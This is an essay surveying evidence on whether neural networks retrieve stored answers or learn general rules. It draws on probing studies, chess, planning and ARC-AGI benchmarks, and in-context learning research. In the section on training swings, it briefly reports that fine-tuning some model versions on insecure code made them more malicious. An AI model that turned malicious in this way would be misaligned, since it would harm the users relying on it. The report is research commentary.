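Accurate predictions do not guarantee that a network has found the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in systems it had not been trained on.

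Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best matched its outputs. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on a cosine of a cosine of one mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a system that had received the true masses and positions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it relied on separate rules of thumb for each task.

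They found something similar in Othello. When they retrained networks to output the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the incorrect boards had the same legal moves as the real ones. Predicting legal moves requires only part of the board, so training did little to make the networks represent the rest in a reusable form. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which tested whether a network uses a board for its original task, not whether it can easily reuse that board for new tasks.

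Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the failure with orbits on how Vafa's team presented the data. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made every interval a separate symbol. The network therefore started out treating neighbouring positions as unrelated, and training only partly corrected this. Its internal representation of a circular orbit was a set of blurred clumps. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't work out a force that depends on them.

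Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, in a simplified version of the problem. A network that received up to 100 past positions internally represented the size and shape of each ellipse almost perfectly, while one that received only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly instead. They call the first a Keplerian model and the second a Newtonian model.

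A little algebra shows how strongly the second design favours Newton. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network given only two positions can hardly predict the third without using something equivalent to acceleration, which is force per unit of mass. By limiting the network to two positions, its designers largely determined which kind of model would form, as the selection view would predict, though they did not supply the formula for the force. Liu and colleagues' description of the Keplerian network as a mere curve-fitter that in effect memorises its training distribution seems too harsh, because fitting an ellipse to a new planet's positions and continuing it is a calculation. The Keplerian network's long-range predictions were also more accurate than those of the two-position network. But an ellipse does not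 specify the force, so the Keplerian network would be a poor starting point for other problems in mechanics.

### Image generators that assemble patches

The retrieval view succeeds most clearly with a class of image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it creates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the known fact that a model that removed noise perfectly could only reproduce its training images. At each step, its estimate of the noise-free image would be an average of the training images, weighted by how closely each resembles the current noisy picture. Each step towards one training image increases that image's weight in the average, so the picture keeps moving towards it until it becomes an exact copy.

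Any originality must therefore come from something that keeps the model from the perfect solution. Kamb and Ganguli identify two features of convolutional networks, a common design for images. Such a network decides how to change each pixel by looking only at a patch around it, and it applies the same operations everywhere in the picture. The best possible guess under these limits is

guess for a pixel = sum over all training patches of (weight × colour at the patch's centre).

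The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the patches most like the noisy one. Distant parts of the picture can now move towards patches from different training images, and a patch from one corner of a training image can end up in a different corner of the picture. The result is a new image made of patches from the training images.

The theory's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model could produce only those two. Under the theory, a model that works with patches of 3 × 3 pixels can produce any image in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such images grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

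Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the pictures. The formula needed no training, but it used patch sizes measured in the trained networks, where patches shrink as the noise clears. On four collections of small images, it explained between 94% and 96% of the variation in the pixels of a typical picture for the network it fitted best. It also predicted mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture forms a leg without any information about how many legs there are already.

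This is much stronger evidence for retrieval than Domingos's theorem. The theorem's measure of similarity depends on training, whereas the formula's measure is essentially the difference between pixels, which people can specify beforehand. The formula still describes the network's output rather than its internal workings, since the network does not keep a list of patches. But anyone with the training images and the patch sizes could predict most of what these networks generate, so "retrieve and blend" is a fair description.

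The theory fits less well once the network includes attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such network, the theory explained about 77% of the variation, compared with 48% for a theory in which the network copies whole images. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object, separate from its background. Some of its pictures made sense but hardly resembled the prediction. Kamb and Ganguli have no full theory of what attention adds, and they tested only networks that make small, simple images, not large systems that make pictures from written descriptions.

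Diffusion models can also do more than rearrange patches. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model that uses attention on images representing numbers in modular sums. The model generalised late, like the networks Nanda and colleagues studied, and it too represented the numbers using repeating waves and combined them with trigonometric identities. A patch from the image of an unseen answer doesn't show which two numbers add up to it, so a model can succeed at this task only by finding the relation between the numbers.

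### Retrieving, blending and computing in one system

Most of these networks both look things up and work things out.

| Network | What it looks up or matches | What it works out |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | The sines and cosines for each number | The angle of the sum, and which answer fits it |
| Othello | Local patterns that make a move legal | Who owns each square after the moves so far |
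| Claude 3.5 Haiku, adding 36 and 59 | The last digit of 6 + 9 | The approximate total, and the number that fits both clues |
| Orbits, with 100 past positions | No stored orbits identified | The ellipse, and the next point on it |
| Convolutional image generator | Patches of training images | Which patches fit the noise and each other |

The sceptics' description fits the image generator best and the addition network worst. The Othello network and the language model fall in between, because they combine many small rules that are often unreliable on their own. It is reasonable to call this "blending" if the word covers combining partial conclusions about the current problem as well as pieces of old answers. Sceptics usually claim that networks blend pieces of old answers, which does not fit the Othello experiments with impossible boards.

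### What inspection of large models cannot yet show

Nobody has explained a large language model as fully as the addition network. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain a single layer that performs one task. The Othello network is over 300 times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, yet short rules explain fewer than half of the neurons in the layer that Singh and colleagues studied most closely. Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out parts of the computation. In their 2026 survey, Gan and colleagues still describe the internal mechanisms of large language models as "elusive".

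Liu and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of probes, which is that researchers have to decide beforehand what to look for. They can look for a board or a force because they already know the rules of Othello and the laws of motion. Nobody has a list of the quantities that a good legal argument or a new scientific idea requires, so a probe has no obvious target in those cases. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the network may represent the same information in other terms, as the Othello network did with "mine" and "yours".

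Researchers cannot say what share of a large model's answers comes from recall and what share from calculation. Tracing an example shows which mechanism the model used for one prompt, but a small change in wording might trigger a different one. Both can also contribute to a single answer. In the Dallas-to-Austin example, the model reached the correct answer through a combination of recall and a two-step chain.

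## How models do on problems unlike their training data

Researchers can test the retrieval view without inspecting a model's internals. They can give the model easy problems unlike any it trained on and check whether it fails. This test requires a definition of "unlike", and the obvious mathematical one does not work.

### Why almost every new input lies outside the training data

Sceptics often say that networks only interpolate. Under a common definition, a new case is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the known cases, meaning that it equals a weighted average of them with no negative weights. With one measurement per case, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two measurements, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

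By this definition, networks hardly ever interpolate, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, point out. A flat lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every known flat in any respect at all, including combinations such as floor area relative to rent. Each extra measurement adds more ways to be extreme. For points spread evenly through a ball with a large number of dimensions d, a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if the number of known points exceeds about

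2^(d/2) ÷ d.

This is 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about 10¹¹⁵ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images.

Real images are spread unevenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections. They used a trained network to turn each image into an embedding of 512 numbers, then kept only 30 of them. Even then, just 14% of the test images from MNIST, 1% from ImageNet and none from CIFAR-10 fell inside the hull of the training images. They conclude that today's successful networks are always extrapolating.

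This refutes the literal claim that networks only interpolate, but it gives little support to the view that they learn rules. A photograph taken a second after a training photograph would almost certainly lie outside the hull too, and recognising it would be easy. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) likewise finds that the CIFAR-10 test images are outside the hull but not very far outside.

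Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that the hull is the wrong shape to look at. If two towns lie on a bend in a road, the places on the road between them are off the straight line that joins the towns, and so outside their hull, yet people would still say they are between the towns. To find the equivalent of this road in some small image classifiers, he trained a second network to compress the activations of 128 neurons into a few numbers and then restore them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In this smaller space, most test images lay inside the hull.

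Balestriero and colleagues had warned that such methods can make points outside the hull appear to be inside it. Each corner of an eight-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but standard techniques for drawing the corners on a flat page put many of them in the middle of the others. The warning applies less here, because the few numbers Bonnasse-Gahot uses retain the information the classifier needs for its answers. More usefully, he found that being inside the hull had no clear connection with accuracy. An image's closeness to the training images predicted accuracy better, and this pattern was stronger in better networks.

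### A sharper meaning for "only interpolates"

The claim should therefore be about how close a problem is to the training data. A model is merely interpolating if it solves problems when it has trained on similar ones but falls to the level of guessing as similar ones become rare in its training data, even though the same rule solves them all. The measure of similarity must not depend on whether the model succeeded.

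A low score on a strange problem can have other causes. It is a failure to generalise only if these conditions hold:

1. The model solves familiar problems that follow the same rule.
2. The strange problem is no harder in itself, for example because it takes no more steps.
3. The model has the information, the memory and the time that the problem requires.

A model that meets all three and still does no better than guessing has not learned the rule in a usable form. If a model gets somewhat worse but stays far above guessing, it has learned something general, though it still depends partly on familiar cases.

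### Chess positions that nobody has played

Chess offers a rare way to estimate familiarity from outside, because databases record which positions people have reached. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used 1,500 positions in three classes of 500:

- Common positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players.
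- Near positions came from ten random legal moves by each side from the normal start, and none was in the database.
- Positions unlike human play had both kings and up to ten random pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name the best move and justify it in up to three sentences. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, then calculated how much worse the move was than the best one, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value). A move that loses fewer than 10 centipawns is about as good as the best move, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum.

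The table gives the share of illegal moves and the average loss. Models gave each move in two notations. The GPT figures use the second, for which the study has complete results, and the Gemini and Claude figures use the first.

| Model | Common | Near | Unlike human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 63% illegal, loss 648 | 82%, 893 | 96%, 989 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 14%, 175 | 28%, 514 | 68%, 849 |
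| GPT-5 (2025), minimal reasoning | 3%, 56 | 21%, 441 | 65%, 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0%, 9 | 0%, 70 | 12%, 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025), minimal reasoning | 0.2%, 14 | 8%, 207 | 52%, 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), reasoning off | 2%, 35 | 17%, 434 | 72%, 830 |

Every model got worse as the positions became less like those in human play. When Pleiss and colleagues ignored illegal moves, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning played about four times better than random in common positions. In the positions unlike human play, none of the GPT models without substantial reasoning beat random legal moves. This comparison is slightly unfair because the models made legal moves in only some of the positions, while the random score covers all of them. Still, the result is close to what the retrieval view predicts.

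Pleiss and colleagues accept that worse moves might only mean that the strange positions are harder. They put more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules, such as how a bishop moves, are the same in every position. But because the pieces in the strange positions stood on random squares, the side to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the common positions and 3.4% of the near ones. A player in check must deal with the threat to the king, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are not. Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in the strange positions were made when the player was in check.

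Check explains only part of GPT-4o's difficulty with strange positions. When positions with check are left out, its share of illegal moves still rose from 33% in near positions to 52% in strange ones. Check explains nearly all of the difficulty for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, which made illegal moves in 22% of the strange positions with check and only 0.9% of those without. GPT-5 could apply the ordinary rules of movement on boards that no game would ever produce, but it had trouble with the rule about check, which seldom matters in familiar openings.

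The answer format also contributed to Claude's illegal moves. In 200 of the 500 strange positions, Claude hit the length limit because it started to reason in writing when the prompt allowed only a short answer. Excluding those positions lowers its share of illegal moves from 72% to 54%, though the remaining positions may have been easier.

Reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in common positions, 85% in near ones and 65% in strange ones. The model wrote about 3,400 tokens per common position and 17,000 per strange one, so each token helped less in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, noting that the average loss in strange positions rose from 16 times that in common ones with minimal reasoning to 25 times with moderate reasoning.

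The ratio rose because the loss in common positions, already small, fell almost to zero, so the rise doesn't support that conclusion. The loss in strange positions fell from about 846 to 299, the largest absolute improvement of the three. If the procedure only amplified memories, it should have helped least in strange positions, where there was least to remember.

The study also reports slow progress between GPT generations in the strange positions, where the loss fell by 9% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Turning on moderate reasoning in GPT-5 cut the loss by 65%. All the other results come from models with little or no reasoning, the newest of which dates from February 2026. The study is therefore good evidence that models answering almost at once relied heavily on familiar positions, but it provides little evidence about how the models of late 2026 perform when they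 have time to reason.

Neural networks can handle these boards. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network learned only from games against itself, had an average loss of at most 54 in any class when given two seconds per position. It tries out moves before choosing one, so this result is not due to the network alone, but randomly scattered pieces are as unlike its own games as they are unlike human games.

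### Sudden swings during training

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models at many stages of training instead of only testing finished models. It used OLMo 3 and Apertus, two model families whose developers published saved versions from throughout training. On its tests, a model that copies a surface pattern gives a different answer from one that does the task.

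| What comes before the question | Question | Copying gives | Doing the task gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Equations that all have the answer 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Reviews with the labels swapped, so praise is "negative" | a favourable review | positive | negative |
| Claims that are obviously true or false | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | no | yes |
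| Nothing | A bat and ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |

In the first test, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The drop and recovery took about 40 billion tokens, or 2% of the training up to that point. Similar swings appeared in the other tests and continued late into training. In one, the prompt gave 90 harmless facts about Hitler without his name. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the model named him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who his doctor was, jumped between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next.

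Wen and colleagues ruled out several mundane explanations for the swings. Scores on ordinary tests of mathematics and general knowledge stayed steady over the same period. The swings also appeared in the probabilities the model gave to each answer, so they do not come from counting near misses as failures. One more training step, even a very large one, barely changed the results. Averaging the parameters of five neighbouring versions of the model reduced the swings but did not remove them.

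The researchers suggest that memorised and general solutions compete for a limited number of parameters. Shallow patterns, such as continuing a sequence, are easy to learn and form early in training. A general method has to form in the same network, and the two can give different answers to the same prompt. On this account, each new stretch of training text strengthens whichever mechanism helps to predict it, possibly weakening the other. A larger network has more parameters for both. This fits the finding that the 7-billion-parameter version often stayed with the copied pattern throughout, while the larger one switched back and forth and did the task more often.

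They also trained a saved version further on text chosen to favour one mechanism or the other. Its behaviour in the first test then settled in the intended direction, but kept swinging when the further training used random text. This supports the idea that the data determines which mechanism prevails. The large swings in the original run are still odd, because the developers had shuffled the data, so each stretch should have contained much the same mixture. Nobody has yet observed the two mechanisms competing inside the network, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

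A model that can subtract could still score 0% on this test, because the 32 worked examples in the prompt fitted two rules, "do the sum" and "add one to the last answer", just as the courier firm's bills fitted several surcharge rules. A small amount of further training changed which rule the model used. This is awkward for both sides of the wider dispute, since the same network could both copy and calculate.

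The preference matters beyond toy problems. When Wen and colleagues repeated the experiments with disguised cities and insecure code on different saved versions, those results also appeared in some versions and not in others. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some versions more malicious and others slightly less so. The researchers also used their tests to pick a version saved after 4.5 trillion tokens of training over one saved after 4.9 trillion. After both received the same further training in mathematics, the earlier version scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8%.

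### Planning problems in disguise

Compared with random chess positions, the renamed planning problems from Kambhampati's group better satisfy the second condition for a failure to generalise. The original task, Blocksworld, is to find a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. In the renamed version, picking up a block is called "attack" and putting one block on another is called "overcome", and the prompt explains what each action requires and changes. The shortest solution has the same number of steps in both versions.

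In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested the largest Llama 3.1 model on 600 problems. It solved 62.6% of the ordinary ones but only 0.8% of the disguised ones, which used misleading words such as "attack". This is a clear failure to generalise. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the group replaced the misleading words with meaningless strings of letters, o1-preview solved only 37.3%, so the words' associations were not the main difficulty.

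o1-preview still depended on familiar words, since its score dropped from 97.8% to 52.8% without them. But a model with no general method would have scored near zero, as the Llama model did. In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as a leading conventional planner. GPT-5 still did worse when the tasks were disguised, but its performance fell less than that of earlier models.

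Altered school problems had a similar history. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has since proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Irrelevant remarks might still occasionally mislead a model that can do this, but the 2024 errors don't show how often.

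Rewording exam questions has given less clear results. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 multiple-choice questions to describe key people and things instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six older models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The fall was nearly 20 points in law and ethics, but each subject had only about 17 questions. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, did no worse on them. One reasoning model got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests that something went wrong with the test.

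### ARC-AGI, from its first version to its third

Another approach is to invent problems that nobody has published, as Chollet did with his ARC-AGI puzzles. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The first grid in a pair might contain scattered shapes, and the second might show the same shapes after they have fallen to the bottom. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The organisers keep some of the puzzles hidden so that nobody can train on them.

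The best commercial model scored 37.6% on the second version of ARC-AGI in December 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025). The winner of the yearly competition, where programs must run offline, scored 24.03%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) both report that Yi-Chia Chen's system won a year later with 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player gets a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number taken by people who were also new to the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level of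 every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

At release the best model scored 0.51%. In the following weeks the ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, but all these scores are now far out of date.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Model keeps its earlier reasoning |
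|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at release | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, the software also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long, but supplies no information about the games. According to OpenAI, these two settings alone tripled GPT-5.6's scores. Part of what had looked like an inability to handle new problems was therefore a lack of memory, the third of the conditions above.

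A model's score also depends on how it organises its work. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against all events so far, and use it to plan moves. With the same parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this method and 95.35% with it, though they reran games that had gone badly and kept the better result. If the model had memorised the public games, it should not have needed the method.

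Chollet's reply that developers have trained on similar puzzles has some merit for the second version. Chollet and colleagues report that the 2025 winner relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles, and Faisal notes that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A network that small can hardly have broad knowledge of the world, so much of its success must come from practice on this type of puzzle.

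Developers may well have trained models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but according to ARC Prize (2026), the hidden games cannot be memorised, and practice on other games does not reveal a new game's rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It described games that were not in its training data, which sceptics said such models could not do, even if one calls this retrieval of a practised method for investigating games. Whether working out the rules during play counts as learning is a separate question, because the model's parameters do not change.

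The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release a fourth version of its ARC-AGI test in early 2027, meant to require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Making the tests harder whenever models pass them is a sensible way to look for remaining weaknesses, but a low score on the newest version is weak evidence of how long a weakness will last. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in less than six months.

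### How people do on unfamiliar problems

Familiar content helps people as well. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. Very few get it right. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students the same puzzle with the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and about three quarters solved it. As with the disguised planning problems, only the content had changed and the logic was the same. The effect was about as large as it was for the Llama model.

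Chess players also depend on familiar patterns. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that a master could reconstruct a position from a real game far better than a beginner after seeing it for a few seconds, but lost most of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master had still learned from experience, so a model's poor performance on unfamiliar problems does not by itself show that it has learned nothing.

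People and models may fail differently. Pleiss and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar position should make a person slower but no less able to follow the rules. They cite an experiment in which novices and experts had to spot a double check, an attack on the king by two pieces at once. When letters replaced the usual chess symbols, both groups took longer but still made errors less than 1% of the time. This is suggestive, but the players had a simple task and could see the board, while the models had to reconstruct the board from a line of text and, in most cases, answer almost immediately. A fair comparison would give people the random positions as text and under similar time pressure, but nobody has run it yet.

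## Whether a finished model can still learn

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games while its parameters stayed fixed, as a model's parameters normally do after training. Some critics accept that training is learning but deny that the finished model ever learns.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he says that an animal or machine learns from experience, by doing something, finding out what happens and changing as a result. Language models train on records of what people wrote, so in his view they learn to imitate people rather than predict the world. A model can generate a reply that a user might give, but Sutton does not count this as a real prediction, because the model "will not be surprised by what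 happens next". The model's parameters stay the same whatever the user replies.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a host pointed out that chatbots keep memories of their users and learn from their prompts. Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." He thinks this matters because the world is far too large for anyone to teach a system about it in advance. For example, a new employee has to find out what particular clients like, which no training set contains.

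In a 2024 interview, François Chollet described prompting as mostly "static inference" by a frozen model. This fits his comparison of a language model to a database of programs, since querying a database does not change it.

Sutton's objection does little to support the claim that networks only search. He says that creating a language model involved generating new concepts by adjusting its weights, and he complains that this happens only once.

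### A learning procedure with fixed parameters

The usual reply is that models learn in context. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the term "in-context learning" in 2020 for a model's ability to infer and perform a new task from its prompt alone. The model's parameters stay fixed, but its activations change with every token, and a calculation on activations can be a learning procedure.

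Suppose a prompt gives three pairs, 1 → 3, 2 → 6 and 3 → 9, and then asks for the output for 10. The unstated rule is to multiply by three. Gradient descent could find it by starting from output = w × input, with w = 0, and improving w step by step. A network can get the same results without changing any parameter by using attention, the operation that lets one position in a text draw on the others:

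1. Multiply the new input by each example's input, which gives 10, 20 and 30.
2. Multiply each result by that example's output, which gives 30, 120 and 270.
3. Add these up and multiply the total, 420, by a small constant stored in the parameters, here 0.05. The prediction is 21.

One step of gradient descent with the matching step size raises w to 2.1, which also gives 21. The layer makes the same calculation for the three examples and subtracts its predictions from their outputs. The next layer works on these differences.

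| Layers | Remaining outputs of the examples | Prediction for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 6, 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.27, 0.54, 0.81 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 0.081, 0.162, 0.243 | 29.19 |

The predictions approach 30, although the input 10 is far outside the range of the examples. If the pairs are 1 → −2, 2 → −4 and 3 → −6 instead, the same three layers give −19.46, close to the right answer of −20. The parameters contain a method for fitting a rule of this kind to whatever examples are in the prompt, not either of the two rules themselves.

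Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a Transformer with suitable parameters can carry out a step of gradient descent on an example in its prompt. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, investigated whether training finds such parameters. They trained small networks on random linear rules, never repeating a rule, and gave ten examples and a new input for each. Once trained, a single attention layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. After a simple rescaling, its parameters also matched a set the researchers had worked out by hand. The layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those used in training.

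Nobody had programmed the layer to use gradient descent, and training rewarded only accurate answers. But the layer matched gradient descent most closely when it used a simplified form of attention, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only part of what large models do.

### Whether language models do the same

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi doubt that these results carry over to language models. Von Oswald's networks were trained on the kind of task they later faced, while language models train on ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMa-7B, some of the hand-built parameter tables would be more than 99.99% zeros, but the real tables have far fewer. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but LLaMa-7B's answers to questions about news topics changed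 when the researchers reordered eight examples.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) disputes the gradient descent explanation even for linear rules. It argues that Transformers use a second-order method, which takes account of how the slope changes and so needs fewer steps. These are good reasons to doubt that language models run gradient descent on their prompts. But the models could still be learning from their prompts, because any other method of fitting a rule to examples would also be learning.

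A more serious possibility is that the prompt only tells the model which familiar task to perform. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) analysed models whose training text mixes many hidden tasks, and concluded that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* reports experiments in which a GPT-2 model struggled with unfamiliar kinds of mathematical function. The model behaved as if it had chosen a kind of function from its training and adjusted it to fit the examples in the prompt.

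But fitting the temperature line also meant adjusting a familiar kind of function to the data, so identifying a task and learning it are hard to separate. How much a model can learn in context also depends on its training. According to the survey in *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a model's in-context learning stays tied to the tasks it trained on if the diversity of those tasks is below a threshold.

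Models can take information from the examples themselves. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), a small network classified 78.3% of new items correctly, but only 49.6%, no better than chance, when the researchers shuffled the examples' labels. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested whether language models could infer altered rules of arithmetic from examples. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 19.0% with no examples to 34.7% with 64, while one with 1.5 billion barely improved. A version of the larger model specialised in mathematics rose to 25.3% with eight examples, then fell to 20.4% with 64, perhaps because it relied more heavily on the usual rules.

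In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 88 billion tokens of text, filtered to exclude anything that American schools teach after fifth grade. Examples in the prompt improved the models' performance on material within that curriculum but hardly helped with anything more advanced. Larger models and further training didn't help much. This is good evidence that a prompt cannot make up for missing groundwork, at least in models of up to 5 billion parameters. A ten-year-old would probably not learn much calculus from a few solved problems either.

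### De Wynter's mixed answer

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (Adrian de Wynter, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks, mostly using artificial strings of symbols to make the models rely on the prompt as much as possible. Each prompt contained up to 100 examples, and the test strings ranged from very similar to the examples to quite different. Each model made 1.89 million predictions. Because de Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%.

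The table shows the highest average score among the four models on some of the tasks, alongside the best score among three conventional learning methods.

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 84% |
| Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Decide whether one string is another reversed | 61% | 72% |
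| Calculate the vending machine's balance | 16% | not tested |

The conventional methods had an advantage in this comparison because they could train on 2,000 examples. The language models usually did best with 50 to 100, far more than the handful that people often consider enough. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models did badly with few examples but nearly caught up as the number grew. They must have been inferring the task from the examples, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a prompt only retrieves a stored program by its description.

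Accuracy fell, however, as the test strings became less like the examples, and it fell most when the models wrote out their steps. Scores on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31 percentage points. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, "albeit not a robust one", using a strict definition that requires a low error rate however the test cases are chosen. The study left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still have some weaknesses.

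### Notes, memory files and new parameters

What a model picks up from a prompt normally disappears when the conversation ends. The simplest remedy is to save it as text. The model writes notes, the surrounding software stores them in a file, and later prompts include them. Preserving the model's earlier reasoning as well can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

A memory file is an index in the ordinary sense, so it is fair to say the system searches it. But the model had to work out what to write there, just as a person with amnesia can work out what to write in the notebook they rely on.

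Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, accepts that some knowledge can stay in the prompt but thinks the parameters must be able to change too. He told Sequoia Capital about people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. A written note could hardly replace a skill they had relied on all their lives.

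Some companies already update released models. Javed's example is the coding tool Cursor, which collects data from thousands or millions of users of its autocomplete model and then adjusts the parameters in one batch. He counts this as continual learning, meaning learning that continues during use, but considers it inefficient because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

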